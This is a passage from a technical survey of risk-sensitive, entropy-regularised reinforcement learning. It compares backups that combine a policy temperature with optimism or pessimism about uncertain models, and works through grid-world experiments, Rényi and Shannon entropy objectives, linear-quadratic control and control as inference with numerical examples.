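V(s) = max_π ext_ψ E Σ_t γ^t { r_t − τ log [π(a_t|s_t)/ρ(a_t|s_t)] − (1/β) log [ψ(θ_t|s_t,a_t)/μ(θ_t|s_t,a_t)] }.

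At each step, π supplies the action, ψ supplies the model θ, and θ supplies the next state. "Ext" has the same meaning as in the variational formula. The agent shifts its belief towards favourable models when β is positive (optimistic) and towards unfavourable models when β is negative (pessimistic).

Separating the first step from the rest turns the objective into a recursion with three layers, which can be solved from the inside out. The innermost layer is the average over chance for a given model:

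G_θ(s,a) = Σ_s′ θ(s′) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

The next layer chooses the biased belief. With μ as the fixed distribution and G_θ as the random quantity, the variational formula gives

Q(s,a) = ext_ψ { E_ψ[G_θ(s,a)] − (1/β) KL(ψ‖μ) } = (1/β) log E_μ[exp(βG_θ(s,a))],

and the belief that attains this value is the tilted one,

ψ(θ|s,a) ∝ μ(θ|s,a) exp(βG_θ(s,a)).

The outer layer is the familiar problem over actions. Its solution is the Gibbs policy for these values of Q, and substituting Q into the soft value gives the complete backup,

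V(s) = τ log Σ_a ρ(a|s) { E_μ[exp(βG_θ(s,a))] }^(1/(βτ)).

The order of the two optimisations does not matter, because the agent holds a separate belief for each action, and the worst belief about an action does not depend on how often the agent takes it.

This backup differs from the chance-node backup only in that it averages over chance, inside G_θ, before exponentiating, whereas the chance-node backup exponentiates the value of each next state and then averages. Averaging first makes the agent neutral to transition risk. If the agent is certain of θ, the expectation over μ disappears and β cancels, leaving the soft planner for a known model.

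At β = 0 the agent plans with the average transition probabilities, because G_θ is linear in θ. The number of observations behind that average affects the plan only when β is not 0. For example, if the agent's belief about a coin's bias is uniform between 0 and 1, the gamble is worth 0.971 at β = −1. After five heads and five tails it is worth 1.145, and its value approaches 1.2 as the agent sees more flips split evenly between heads and tails.

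Grau-Moya and colleagues identify the main limits at τ → 0. The agent becomes a Bayesian planner as β → 0 and a robust planner, which prepares for the worst model it considers possible, as β → −∞. The robust limit depends heavily on which models the belief rules out. A Dirichlet distribution, the standard belief about a list of probabilities, rules out none. Under the worst model, the agent then moves to the worst reachable state with certainty, no matter how many observations contradict that model.

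*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training several neural-network models on recorded data and, at each backup, using the model that gives the lowest target. Where there is plenty of data, the models agree and the pessimism largely disappears. The backup averages the soft value over possible next states before taking the minimum over models, so it too is neutral to transition risk.

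Lin and colleagues also use the previous round's policy as the reference policy. They prove that the worst-case return then never falls from one round to the next, and that the policy converges to a solution of the robust problem without a KL penalty. The temperature therefore controls how quickly the policy changes but not what it converges to. On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, the method scored highest of eight methods on four of the twelve HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets. It was well behind the best method on some others, such as HalfCheetah-Expert (90.7 against 107.2).

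### Why repeated backups converge

Grau-Moya and colleagues first hold π and ψ fixed, which makes the backup linear. Each backup adds γ times an average of the current values to a fixed vector of expected rewards and KL terms. After i backups, the starting guess has weight only γ^i, so every guess leads to the same limit.

To handle the optimised π and ψ, they compare what the backup, written B, does to two different value functions V and V′. The maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions, and the same is true of their minima. Using this once for the policy and once for the belief removes both optimisations. The rewards and the KL terms are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

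max_s |BV(s) − BV′(s)| ≤ γ max_s |V(s) − V′(s)|.

Each backup therefore shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, for any positive τ and either sign of β. If no reward exceeds η in absolute value and the iteration starts from zero, the error after i backups is at most γ^i η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, 66 backups bring the error below 0.01. Most of the computation is within each backup, which requires an integral over θ for every state and action. Grau-Moya and colleagues leave a sampling version for later work.

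### A model redrawn at every visit

The time index on θ in the objective means that the plan treats the unknown probabilities as if they were redrawn from the belief at every visit, even though a real environment usually keeps the same probabilities throughout. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., 2026) calls the first case resampled and the second static.

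The assumption makes repeated exposure look safer than it is. Suppose the agent commits to ten gambles on the two-headed or two-tailed coin at β = −1, with no discounting. If each gamble uses a newly drawn coin, wins and losses partly offset each other and the ten gambles are worth 6.06. If all ten use the same coin, the agent wins them all or loses them all, and they are worth only 0.69.

Even for a risk-neutral agent, the value depends on whether the unknown model is static or redrawn at each step. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability that is uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of one half, the expected return is 1.386 if the probability is static and 1.333 if it is redrawn at each step. Long runs are more common under the static model because a high probability of continuing stays high.

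The plan also doesn't account for what the agent could learn. Suppose the agent chooses between the sure 1 and the second coin twice, at β = −0.5 and τ near zero. The planner values each toss at 0.86, so it takes the sure reward both times, for a total of 2. A better plan is to toss first and toss again only after heads. This returns 4.8 if the coin has two heads and 1 if it has two tails, for a certainty equivalent of 2.11. The planner misses this plan because it uses the same belief in both rounds. Replanning after each round doesn't help, since an agent that never tosses the coin gets no new data. A higher τ would at least make it toss the coin occasionally.

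The simplification makes planning more tractable. An agent that anticipates learning has to plan over every history it might observe, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with the horizon. Benyamine and colleagues point out that even maximising the average return over several candidate models is NP-hard when the model is static, but dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently when the model is redrawn.

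They also prove a more general limit on Bellman equations when a risk measure is applied, across models, to the expected discounted return. Among monotone measures that depend only on the distribution of that return, a Bellman equation can handle only the worst case and the best case if the model is static, and also the ordinary expectation if the model is redrawn. It cannot handle the entropic measure at a finite nonzero β in either setting.

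This doesn't contradict the convergence proof. Grau-Moya and colleagues' backup reapplies the entropic measure at every step, and its unique solution is a nested valuation. Benyamine and colleagues mention nesting as one way to keep a Bellman equation, though it makes the criterion harder to interpret. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis instead apply β once, to the expected return of each static model, and have to use approximate dynamic programming or policy gradients.

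### Which corridor each agent takes

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the planner on a grid with a start, a goal, walls and holes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for an ordinary move. After reaching the goal or falling into a hole, the agent returns to the start. Some squares are chance tiles, which push the agent to a neighbouring square with probabilities the agent does not know. The discount factor is 0.9, the reference policy is uniform, and in the first experiment the belief about the chance tiles is uniform and fixed.

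| 1/τ | β | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | Broad lower corridor, on the assumption that its chance tiles are favourable |
| 3 | −400 | Broad upper corridor |
| 11 | −400 | Narrow upper corridor, the shortest route without chance tiles |
| 11 | 400 | Narrow lower corridor, which includes two chance tiles |

The sign of β determines whether the agent goes through the upper or the lower part of the grid, and τ determines whether it uses a broad or a narrow corridor. An agent with 1/τ = 3 avoids narrow corridors because its own random moves could take it into a hole. It could rule out those moves, but if two of four equally likely moves lead into holes, doing so lowers its objective by τ log 2 per step, which is 0.23 at 1/τ = 3 and 0.06 at 1/τ = 11. Over several steps, the larger reduction can cancel most of the goal's reward of 1.

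Setting β to ±400 is close to assuming the worst or best case on this reward scale. If the belief is uniform and a chance tile leads to one of two squares whose values differ by 1, the agent at β = −400 values the tile only 0.015 above the worse square. The experiment therefore covers the two extremes and provides little evidence about a moderately pessimistic agent.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also ran each policy for 20,000 steps in a friendly and an unfriendly version of the grid, where a chance tile pushes the agent in one direction with probability 0.999. The choice of version affects the optimistic policies most, because their routes cross the chance tiles.

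### Exploration that fades and exploration that stays

In the second experiment, the agent learned for 300 steps. It planned again before every move and, whenever it entered a chance tile, updated its belief with the transition it observed. Grau-Moya and colleagues either fixed 1/τ at 12 and set β to 0.2, 5 or 20, or fixed β at 0.2 and set 1/τ to 5, 8 or 12. They measured exploration by counting visits to chance tiles. After each update, they sampled ten runs of 2,000 steps to estimate the average reward.

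A higher policy temperature τ produced more exploration but could lower long-run reward. The agent keeps choosing inferior actions after learning which ones they are, because τ does not change with the data. Greater optimism also produced a lot of exploration but no lasting loss, since β has no effect once the data have removed the model uncertainty.

By the small-β expansion, the optimism bonus for an uncertain action is roughly (β/2) times the variance of G_θ under the belief. If there are two possible next states whose values differ by 1, the initial belief is uniform and the observations split evenly, that variance is 1/(4(n + 3)) after n visits. At β = 20, the bonus thus falls to about 0.024 after 100 visits and 0.0025 after 1,000.

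However, optimism can reduce reward early in learning. A very optimistic agent keeps returning to a bad route until it has seen enough failures, and at the very start of learning, the agent with β = 0.2 earned more reward than the more optimistic agents. The spread that Grau-Moya and colleagues report is across the ten test runs, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the agent learned again from scratch.

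Eriksson and Dimitrakakis found a similar drawback in their own grid world, averaged over about 100 runs. Risk-seeking agents explored too much and had higher regret, which is the reward lost relative to the best risk-neutral policy. Risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. How well optimism works depends on its strength. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), which introduced K-learning, shows that a risk-seeking exponential utility can explore efficiently under model uncertainty.

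Grau-Moya and colleagues did not use a negative β in any of their learning runs. A negative β would make the learner pessimistic, which creates the opposite problem. A pessimistic learner avoids unknown tiles, gets no data about them and so stays pessimistic about them. Policy randomness would help such an agent, because occasional accidental visits would correct the belief.

### Information costs on transitions, and constraints on model risk

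Grau-Moya and colleagues name an earlier framework with two information costs as a relative of theirs. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, add up the information that the agent and its environment process from now on. Each step contributes

log [P(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] + log [π(a|s)/π̂(a)],

where p̂ is a uniform prior over states and π̂ is the policy's own average over those states. The agent minimises the expected total minus β times the expected reward. Their β is a multiplier on reward and corresponds to 1/τ here, so a single temperature sets the price of both costs.

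The environment's transition probabilities are given, so the agent can affect the first cost only by choosing actions with different consequences. With a uniform prior, that cost is lower for unpredictable transitions. At τ = 0.5, it is 0.35 higher for a move with a certain result than for a move that leads to either of two states with equal probability, even if all the states are equally valuable. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the information cost on transitions as essentially a risk-sensitive objective. That description fits Ortega and Braun's decision trees, where the KL cost tilts the probabilities of chance moves, better than it fits this case. Tishby and Polani obtain tilted transition probabilities only in what they call a perfectly adapted environment, where they optimise the environment as well as the policy.

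In the maze example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. At a high temperature it walks almost randomly, so it reaches the goal slowly but processes little information. As the temperature falls to zero, the agent finds a shortest route, and if several are equally short, it picks the one that requires the least information.

Later work keeps the beliefs about models and drops the policy temperature. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) maximises the average return over models drawn from a Bayesian posterior, subject to a floor on the entropic risk measure across those models. "Soft-robust" means the agent weighs models by their plausibility instead of preparing for the worst one. The paper's risk exponent corresponds to β = −0.9. The constraint has no effect while the risk measure is above the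 floor, unlike a penalty in the objective, which always has some effect.

Their first test shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. The agent chooses among three assets with random payoffs. One has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, and another has a mean of 3 but never pays less than 1. The risk-neutral method chooses the first and the soft-robust method chooses the second. But the stated objective averages over chance within each model, so an agent that knew these distributions would compare only the means. The soft-robust choice makes sense only if the agent treats the random payoffs as uncertainty about the model.

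The second and third tests separate the two better. In an inventory problem with both kinds of uncertainty, a method averse to transition risk and the soft-robust method both reduced the variance of returns, and the soft-robust method did slightly better. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the dynamics are deterministic and only the model is uncertain. The returns of the method averse to transition risk had as much variance there as those of the risk-neutral method. The soft-robust method cut the variance by more than half and kept the average return close to that of the risk-neutral method.

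## Where the entropy term sits relative to the exponential

The chance-node backup does not apply β to the agent's own random choice of action. Several papers instead sum the rewards over the whole run, include an entropy term, and apply the entropic risk measure to the total. How the entropy term is included can change the optimal policy, even in a deterministic environment.

The table shows four objectives for a single state, where Q(a) is the value of each action.

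| Objective | What the agent maximises over π |
|---|---|
| Chance-only | Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ) |
| Log-probability | (1/β) log Σ π(a) exp{β[Q(a) − τ log(π(a)/ρ(a))]} |
| Shannon | (1/β) log Σ π(a) exp(βQ(a)) − τ KL(π‖ρ) |
| Rényi | (1/β) log Σ π(a) exp(βQ(a)) + τ H_{1+βτ}(π) |

Bhole et al. and Rosas et al. both write down the backup with two exponents, which comes from the chance-only objective. Ito and Kashima derive the log-probability and Rényi objectives. Jia uses the log-probability objective in continuous time, arguing that the regulariser is a fictitious reward for acting randomly and so belongs with the actual reward. Enders et al. put the Shannon entropy of the whole action distribution inside the exponential. This entropy doesn't depend on which action the agent draws, so it comes out of the exponential in the single-state formula. These papers mostly use entropy without a reference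 policy, which differs from using a uniform reference policy ρ only by a constant in the objectives.

As β goes to zero, all four become the ordinary soft objective, because the average of −log π(a) under π and the Rényi entropy of order one both equal the Shannon entropy.

The differences between placing the entropy term inside and outside the exponential are clearest when returns are deterministic. Suppose the agent has two actions, with returns of 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.5 and β = −1. The Gibbs policy takes the better action with probability 0.88, and the soft value is 0.717.

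### Each action's log-probability inside the exponential

Write G for the Gibbs policy, so that G(a) = ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z with Z = Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). The soft value is then τ log Z, and rearranging the definition gives exp(βQ(a)) = [Z G(a)/ρ(a)]^(βτ). Putting this into the log-probability objective cancels ρ and leaves

τ log Z + (1/β) log Σ π(a)^(1−βτ) G(a)^(βτ).

The Rényi divergence of order α is

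D_α(π‖G) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ π(a)^α G(a)^(1−α).

At α = 1 − βτ, the second term of the objective is exactly −τ times this divergence. The log-probability objective is therefore

τ log Z − τ D_{1−βτ}(π‖G).

For any positive order, the divergence is zero when π = G and positive otherwise. So as long as βτ is below one, the Gibbs policy is the unique optimum and its value is the soft value, just as for the chance-only objective. (At βτ = 1 the order is zero, and every policy that gives each action some probability does equally well.)

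The result carries over to several steps if there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so later steps affect Q only through the average of exp(βV(s′)), and Q follows the same formula as in the chance-node backup. Working backwards from the last step, we find that the two objectives give the same values and policies at every step. Bhole and colleagues point out an overlap with Ito and Kashima in a limiting case, but the two sets of recursions agree whenever βτ is below one.

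When the entropy term is inside the exponential, the agent can randomise without β affecting its choice, because the log-probability term exactly offsets the differences in reward between actions. In the example, the better action gives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.283, and the worse action gives a reward of 0 plus a bonus of 0.717. Both totals are 0.717, so there is no variation for β to act on. The reward itself still varies, since the agent receives 0 in 12% of runs, and an agent averse to variation in the reward alone would not be indifferent to this.

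Away from the optimum, the two objectives differ. A policy π falls short of the soft value by τ KL(π‖G) on the chance-only objective and by τ D_{1−βτ}(π‖G) on the log-probability objective. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so when β is negative, no suboptimal policy scores higher on the log-probability objective than on the chance-only objective. In the example, choosing evenly between the actions scores 0.50 on the chance-only objective and 0.38 on the log-probability objective.

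The choice of objective can change the ranking of two policies. Always taking the better action scores 0.653 on both objectives. Taking it 70% of the time scores 0.659 on the chance-only objective but 0.622 on the log-probability objective. This matters when a neural network cannot represent the Gibbs policy exactly, because the best available approximation then depends on the objective.

### The same identity over whole runs

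Ito and Kashima derived the log-probability objective from control as inference, which turns the search for a policy into a question about probabilities. The method labels each step of a run "optimal" with probability exp(r/τ). Subtracting a constant from the rewards keeps this probability at most one. Given that every step is labelled "optimal", the probability of a run is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(total reward/τ). This target distribution is p*, and p_π is the distribution of runs under the agent's policy.

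The standard approach chooses the policy that minimises KL(p_π‖p*), which gives the soft planner with β = 0. Ito and Kashima replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. Both distributions contain the environment's transition probabilities, so these cancel in the ratio of p_π to p*. What remains is the product of the ratios π/ρ, multiplied by exp(−total reward/τ) and a constant. Raising this to the power −βτ and averaging over runs gives

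(1/β) log E_π[exp{β Σ_t (r_t − τ log[π(a_t|s_t)/ρ(a_t|s_t)])}] = τ log E_ρ[exp(Σ_t r_t/τ)] − τ D_{1−βτ}(p_π‖p*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so maximising the log-probability objective is the same as minimising the Rényi divergence of order 1 − βτ from the target. Ito and Kashima prove this for a uniform reference policy and τ = 1.

Unlike the single-state identity, this one usually leaves a positive divergence at the optimum, because the agent controls its actions but not their random outcomes. Take the earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even gamble for 2.4 or 0, again with τ = 0.5 and β = −1. The target puts probability 0.89 on winning the gamble, 0.11 on the sure reward and only 0.007 on losing. No policy can come close to this target, because the gamble is equally likely to win or lose. The best policy still has a divergence of 1.85 nats, and subtracting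 half of that from the constant term, 1.77, gives the state's value of 0.84.

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, interpret the order of the divergence by how it penalises differences between the policy and the target. Orders above one, which correspond to risk aversion, heavily penalise runs that are much more common under the policy than under the target, and these mostly have low rewards. In the gamble example, losing runs make up 16% of all runs but contribute 29% of the average inside the divergence. Orders below one, which correspond to risk-seeking, penalise runs that are overrepresented under the policy less and put more weight on covering everything that is likely under the target.

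If the environment is deterministic, the policy can reproduce the target exactly, so the divergence is zero at every positive order and β has no effect on the optimal policy. Ito and Kashima stress that this is not obvious, because the regularised policy makes the system random even when the environment is not. Bhole and colleagues give a simpler reason for the chance-only objective. A pessimistic belief about the next state must stay within what the true dynamics allow, and deterministic dynamics allow only one next state.

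### Paths of a noisy system

Kataoka and colleagues extend the equivalence to continuous-time systems, but they use the divergence differently. Noise already moves the system, and their controller adds a push that it does not choose at random. The divergence measures how far this push shifts the distribution of paths from the reference, which is the distribution without any push.

Girsanov's theorem turns this divergence into a quadratic penalty on the control. The entropy term therefore disappears, leaving an ordinary risk-sensitive control objective with this penalty. The equivalence requires the noise and the control to act on the system in the same directions, and the penalty to be larger in directions with less noise.

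These conditions tie the two parameters together. If the control penalty is c times the inverse of the noise strength, the equivalence requires

1/τ = 1/c + β.

For c = 1, a controller with β = −0.5 must have τ = 2, so the order of the divergence is also 2. Since τ must be positive, the construction covers only β above −1/c. Once the machine and control cost are fixed, a designer can choose the risk parameter or the temperature, but not both.

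This complicates one of the paper's interpretations. Kataoka and colleagues observe that, at a fixed temperature, a more risk-averse setting lowers the control penalty and lets the controller apply stronger control. But the lower penalty itself encourages stronger control, so the change isn't due to risk aversion alone. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, one would hold the control penalty fixed and let the temperature change.

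### Shannon entropy inside the exponential

Under the Shannon objective, the agent receives the same entropy bonus whichever action it draws. The bonus no longer offsets the difference between a good draw and a bad one, so the agent's own randomness counts as risk under β.

To find the optimum, write M = E_π[exp(βQ)] and differentiate the objective with respect to π(a). At an optimum the derivative must be the same for every action:

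exp(βQ(a))/(βM) − τ log [π(a)/ρ(a)] = constant.

Solving for the policy gives

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp( exp(βQ(a)) / (βτM) ).

This is an exponential of an exponential, and M depends on the policy, so solving the condition requires iteration. In the example, repeated substitution starts from the Gibbs probability of 0.88, gives 0.945, 0.959 and 0.961, then settles at 0.962. Risk aversion cuts the probability of the worse action from 12% to about 4%, even though each action's result is certain.

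As β approaches zero, exp(βQ) is approximately 1 + βQ and M approaches one. Normalising the probabilities cancels the constant part and leaves exp(Q/τ), the Gibbs policy. The better action's probability is 0.889 at β = −0.1, still close to the Gibbs probability, and 0.998 at β = −2. A risk-seeking agent becomes more random, and the probability falls to 0.81 at β = 1.

Enders and colleagues nevertheless use the Gibbs form when they update the policy. To prove that each update improves the policy, they assume that β is close to zero and the discount factor is close to one, and they replace E[exp(βX)] with exp(βE[X]), which amounts to ignoring risk in the choice of action. This works for small β but not at β = −1 in the example, where the Gibbs policy scores 0.650 on the Shannon objective, slightly less than always taking the better action (0.653) and below the true optimum (0.671). Enders and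 colleagues set the temperature to zero after an initial phase of training, so the mismatch disappears in their final policies.

This objective can also have more than one local maximum when the agent is risk-averse. For negative β, the entropic risk of a mixture of actions is below the average of the actions' values, so mixing brings a penalty as well as an entropy bonus. At τ = 1 and β = −10, one maximum gives the better action a probability of 0.556 and scores 0.07, while the other gives it a probability of almost exactly 1 and scores 0.31. A learner that starts from an even policy and improves it gradually will stop at the lower maximum. The log-probability objective has only one maximum when βτ is below one.

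The length of a time step also matters. If the agent splits the original decision, with τ = 0.5 and β = −1, into 100 separate decisions, each with a hundredth of the payoff and a hundredth of the temperature, the optimal probability under the Shannon objective falls from 0.96 to 0.88. Good and bad draws average out over many small decisions, so the agent's own randomness adds hardly any risk. In the continuous-time limit, the Shannon and log-probability objectives lead to the same Gibbs policy, although they differ in discrete time. Jia describes Enders and colleagues as making the same choice as he does, but he works in continuous time, where the choice doesn't affect the optimal policy.

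### Rényi entropy inside the exponential

Once the log-probability is inside the exponential, its average is no longer the policy's entropy. Ito and Kashima therefore looked for another extension that keeps a true entropy term, and used the Rényi entropy

H_α(π) = [1/(α(1 − α))] log Σ π(a)^α,

with order α = 1 + βτ. The more common definition divides by 1 − α alone. With that definition, the same objective would need a weight of τ/(1 + βτ) on the entropy instead of τ.

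Substituting this entropy into the objective and collecting terms gives

(1/β) log { Σ π(a) exp(βQ(a)) / [Σ π(a)^(1+βτ)]^(1/(1+βτ)) }.

For positive β, Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by a product of norms, gives the largest possible value of this ratio. It also says when the bound is reached, which is when π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). A reversed form of the inequality covers negative β. The optimal policy is thus the Gibbs policy again, but the value of the state is

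V(s) = [τ/(1 + βτ)] log Σ exp( (1 + βτ) Q(a)/τ ).

The policy formula contains 1/τ, and the value formula contains 1/τ + β. Ito and Kashima's theorem excludes βτ = −1, where the entropy has order zero and its definition does not apply.

The table compares the four objectives for the two actions worth 1 and 0. The Rényi value is shown minus a constant, so that a state whose two actions are both worth 0 has a value of zero under every objective.

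| Objective | Probability of the better action | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-only | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Log-probability | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Shannon | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Rényi | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The lower value under the Rényi objective affects whether the agent goes to this state, but not what it does there. Suppose an earlier move leads either to this state or to one with two actions both worth 0.65. The agent goes to the state with unequal actions 53% of the time under the log-probability objective and 48.5% of the time under the Rényi objective. So β changes the policy even though the environment is deterministic.

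With deterministic dynamics, an agent using the Rényi objective values future states like an ordinary soft planner with temperature τ/(1 + βτ), but it acts with temperature τ. In the example, it plans with temperature 1 and acts with temperature 0.5. Stronger risk aversion makes the mismatch worse. When βτ is below −1, the exponent in the value formula is negative, so the worst action influences the state's value most. At β = −4, the agent still takes the better action 88% of the time, but the state's value is only 0.28, less than the 0.5 average return from choosing evenly between the actions.

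The chance-only and log-probability objectives better suit an agent that should treat its own randomness as harmless exploration. With the log-probability objective, a learner can also score complete runs directly, without separating the agent's randomness from the environment's. If a random action can do real damage, the Shannon objective gives a risk-averse agent a reason to randomise less, but it makes the policy more complicated. The Rényi objective keeps a true entropy and a simple policy, but its behaviour is harder to justify because β can change the value of a state in which nothing is left to chance.

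### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Ito and Kashima obtain the optimal policy explicitly when the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise, and the cost is quadratic. The optimal regularised policy is then a normal distribution whose mean is the action that risk-sensitive control would choose without regularisation. In other problems, regularisation generally shifts the mean as well.

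A scalar case shows why. Let the next state be x + u + w, where u is the action and w is noise with variance one, and let each step cost (x² + u²)/2. Suppose the future cost from state x is Πx²/2 plus a constant. If the agent's action moves the average next state to m, the entropic risk measure turns the future cost into

½ [Π/(1 + βΠ)] m² + constant.

We write Π̃ for the coefficient of m². When β is negative, Π̃ is larger than Π, so a risk-averse agent acts as if being away from zero were penalized more heavily. The total cost of action u is u²/2 + Π̃(x + u)²/2, a parabola in u with its minimum at u = −Kx, where K = Π̃/(1 + Π̃).

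The Gibbs policy for a parabola is a normal distribution centred on the lowest point. Here its mean is −Kx and its variance is

τ/(1 + Π̃) = τ(1 − K).

The soft value differs from the minimum cost only by a constant, so the temperature has no effect on K at earlier steps either. One step further back, the coefficient Π becomes 1 + K, and repeating the calculation gives the policy for any horizon. The table shows what the policy converges to as the horizon grows.

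| β | Share of the state corrected per step, K | Policy variance divided by τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| −0.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| −0.4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| → −0.5 | → 1 | → 0 |

Risk aversion makes the agent correct the state more strongly and randomise less. It randomises less because the environment's noise makes the cost rise more steeply around the best action, so a policy with a fixed temperature stays closer to that action. The log-probability objective does not treat the agent's own draws as risk, so they do not cause the reduction in randomness.

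Ito and Kashima show that the Rényi objective gives the same normal policy, because the different coefficient in its value changes only the constant. For the Shannon objective, the optimal policy is not normal. Among normal policies, the best one has the same mean, but its variance is smaller by a factor of 1 + |β|τ if the agent is risk-averse. At β = −0.4 and τ = 0.5, the agent's own randomness therefore reduces the policy's variance by a further sixth.

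The solution exists only while 1 + βΠ is positive. Beyond that point, the exponential of the cost grows faster than the probability of large noise shrinks, so the expected exponential is infinite whatever the agent does. With one step left, Π is 1, so β must be above −1. This limit rises to about −0.586 with two steps left and to −0.5 for a long horizon. A β that works on a short task can therefore make a longer version unsolvable. The condition does not include the temperature τ, so changing τ cannot restore the solution.

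## When the two parameters become one

Several methods in control and reinforcement learning use a single parameter to set both how random the policy is and how much weight a good but uncertain outcome gets. The two-parameter backup sets these separately. The condition under which the two parameters become one differs between methods, and so does the resulting behaviour. Some of these agents rely on good luck they cannot influence, while others can influence the outcomes they favour.

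### Equal exponents for choice and chance

Write z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ) and leave out discounting. In the two-parameter backup, substituting Q into the soft value then gives

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) { E[z(s′)^(βτ)] }^(1/(βτ)).

If βτ = 1, both powers disappear:

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) E[z(s′)].

This equation is linear in z, so a planner can use ordinary linear algebra. Following it to the end of a run gives

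V(s) = τ log E_ρ[exp(total reward/τ)].

The right-hand side is the entropic risk measure of the return when the agent follows the reference policy ρ, so a planner can estimate it by running ρ many times, without searching for the best action. With a discount factor below one, z(s′) would be raised to the power γ and the equation would no longer be linear.

In the choice between a sure 1 and an even gamble for 2.4 or 0, take τ = 0.5 and β = 2. The reference policy produces the sure 1 half the time and each result of the gamble a quarter of the time, so z = 0.5e² + 0.25e^4.8 + 0.25 = 34.3. The state's value is 0.5 log 34.3 = 1.77, which matches the nested calculation.

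Dividing each of the three terms by their sum gives the control-as-inference posterior, in which the sure reward has probability 0.108, winning the gamble 0.885 and losing it 0.007. The agent's policy is the marginal of this posterior over actions, so the agent gambles 89% of the time.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same backup from probabilistic inference and warns that it makes the agent risk-seeking, because one very good outcome can dominate the average. In the example, changing the losing payoff from 0 to −100 lowers the gamble's mean from 1.2 to −48.8 but the agent's value for it only from 2.058 to 2.053, so the agent still gambles 89% of the time.

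Conditioning on "optimal" revises the probabilities of outcomes as well as actions. Given that the agent gambled and the run was optimal, the probability that the coin won is 0.992. The agent can adopt the revised action probabilities, but the coin stays fair. Levine describes this conditioning as assuming that the agent also controls the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. At βτ = 1, the penalty is τ per nat for changing either the action probabilities or the dynamics. Moving the coin's winning probability from 0.5 to 0.992 would incur a penalty of 0.32, much less than the resulting gain in average payoff, from 1.2 to 2.38.

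Levine corrects this by fixing the outcome probabilities at their true values and fitting only the policy. This sets β to zero, and the agent gambles 60% of the time. With the original payoffs, this policy scores 1.11 on average reward minus the penalty for departing from ρ, compared with 1.00 for the posterior policy.

Lowering the temperature τ doesn't remove the optimism, because it also raises β = 1/τ. The merged agent becomes the best-case planner as τ goes to zero, and it becomes risk-neutral but only copies the reference policy as τ goes to infinity. No value of τ gives the ordinary Bellman planner, which is both greedy and risk-neutral.

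### Equal size, opposite sign

Setting β = −1/τ doesn't merge the parameters, although they are equally large. The backup becomes

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) / E[1/z(s′)],

which takes an ordinary average over actions and a harmonic mean over outcomes.

A single exponent cannot replace τ and β. Suppose one agent chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 with an even reference policy, while a fair coin decides between the same payoffs for another. A single exponent would always give these two situations the same value. With τ = 0.5 and β = 2, the parameters merge and both situations are worth 0.717. With β = −2, the choice is still worth 0.717, but the coin flip is worth only 0.283.

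### An objective that ignores the policy

The merged backup has a well-defined best policy if β acts only on chance. Trouble starts when the objective also puts the log-probabilities of the agent's actions inside the exponential. The agent then maximises

(1/β) log E_π[ exp(β · total reward) × (product of ρ/π over the actions taken)^(βτ) ].

At βτ = 1, the product of ratios is the weight that converts an average over runs of π into one over runs of ρ, so the objective equals (1/β) log E_ρ[exp(β · total reward)], which doesn't contain π.

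In the example, every policy that gives both actions some probability therefore scores 1.77, whether it gambles 1% or 99% of the time. Only ruling out an action changes the score, because the average then excludes that action's runs. Always taking the sure reward scores 0.65 and always gambling scores 1.71.

Maximising this objective at βτ = 1 thus cannot single out the posterior policy. Ito and Kashima show that the optimal policy is unique for every βτ below one and converges to the posterior policy as βτ approaches one. They present this as the first account of what the posterior policy optimises when the dynamics are random.

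Near the limit the preference is very weak. At τ = 0.5 and β = 1.98 (βτ = 0.99), an agent that chooses evenly between the two actions loses only 0.0018 relative to the optimum. If β acts only on chance, the same policy loses 0.24. Ito and Kashima's formula for the gradient of the objective contains the factor 1 − βτ, so a learner that uses sampled gradients would have almost no signal to follow.

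When βτ exceeds one, the objective has no upper bound. An action with probability π(a) contributes a term proportional to π(a)^(1−βτ), and because the exponent is negative, this term grows without limit as the action becomes rarer. The agent gets a large bonus for drawing an unlikely action, and a sufficiently risk-seeking agent gives that bonus heavy weight despite its rarity. At τ = 0.5 and β = 4, the Gibbs policy scores 1.92, an even split scores 2.06, and a policy that gambles once in a million decisions scores 5.33. The Gibbs policy now has the lowest score of any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

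The two-parameter backup still works when β is above 1/τ because the penalty on the policy stays outside the exponential. Its Gibbs policy is optimal for any β.

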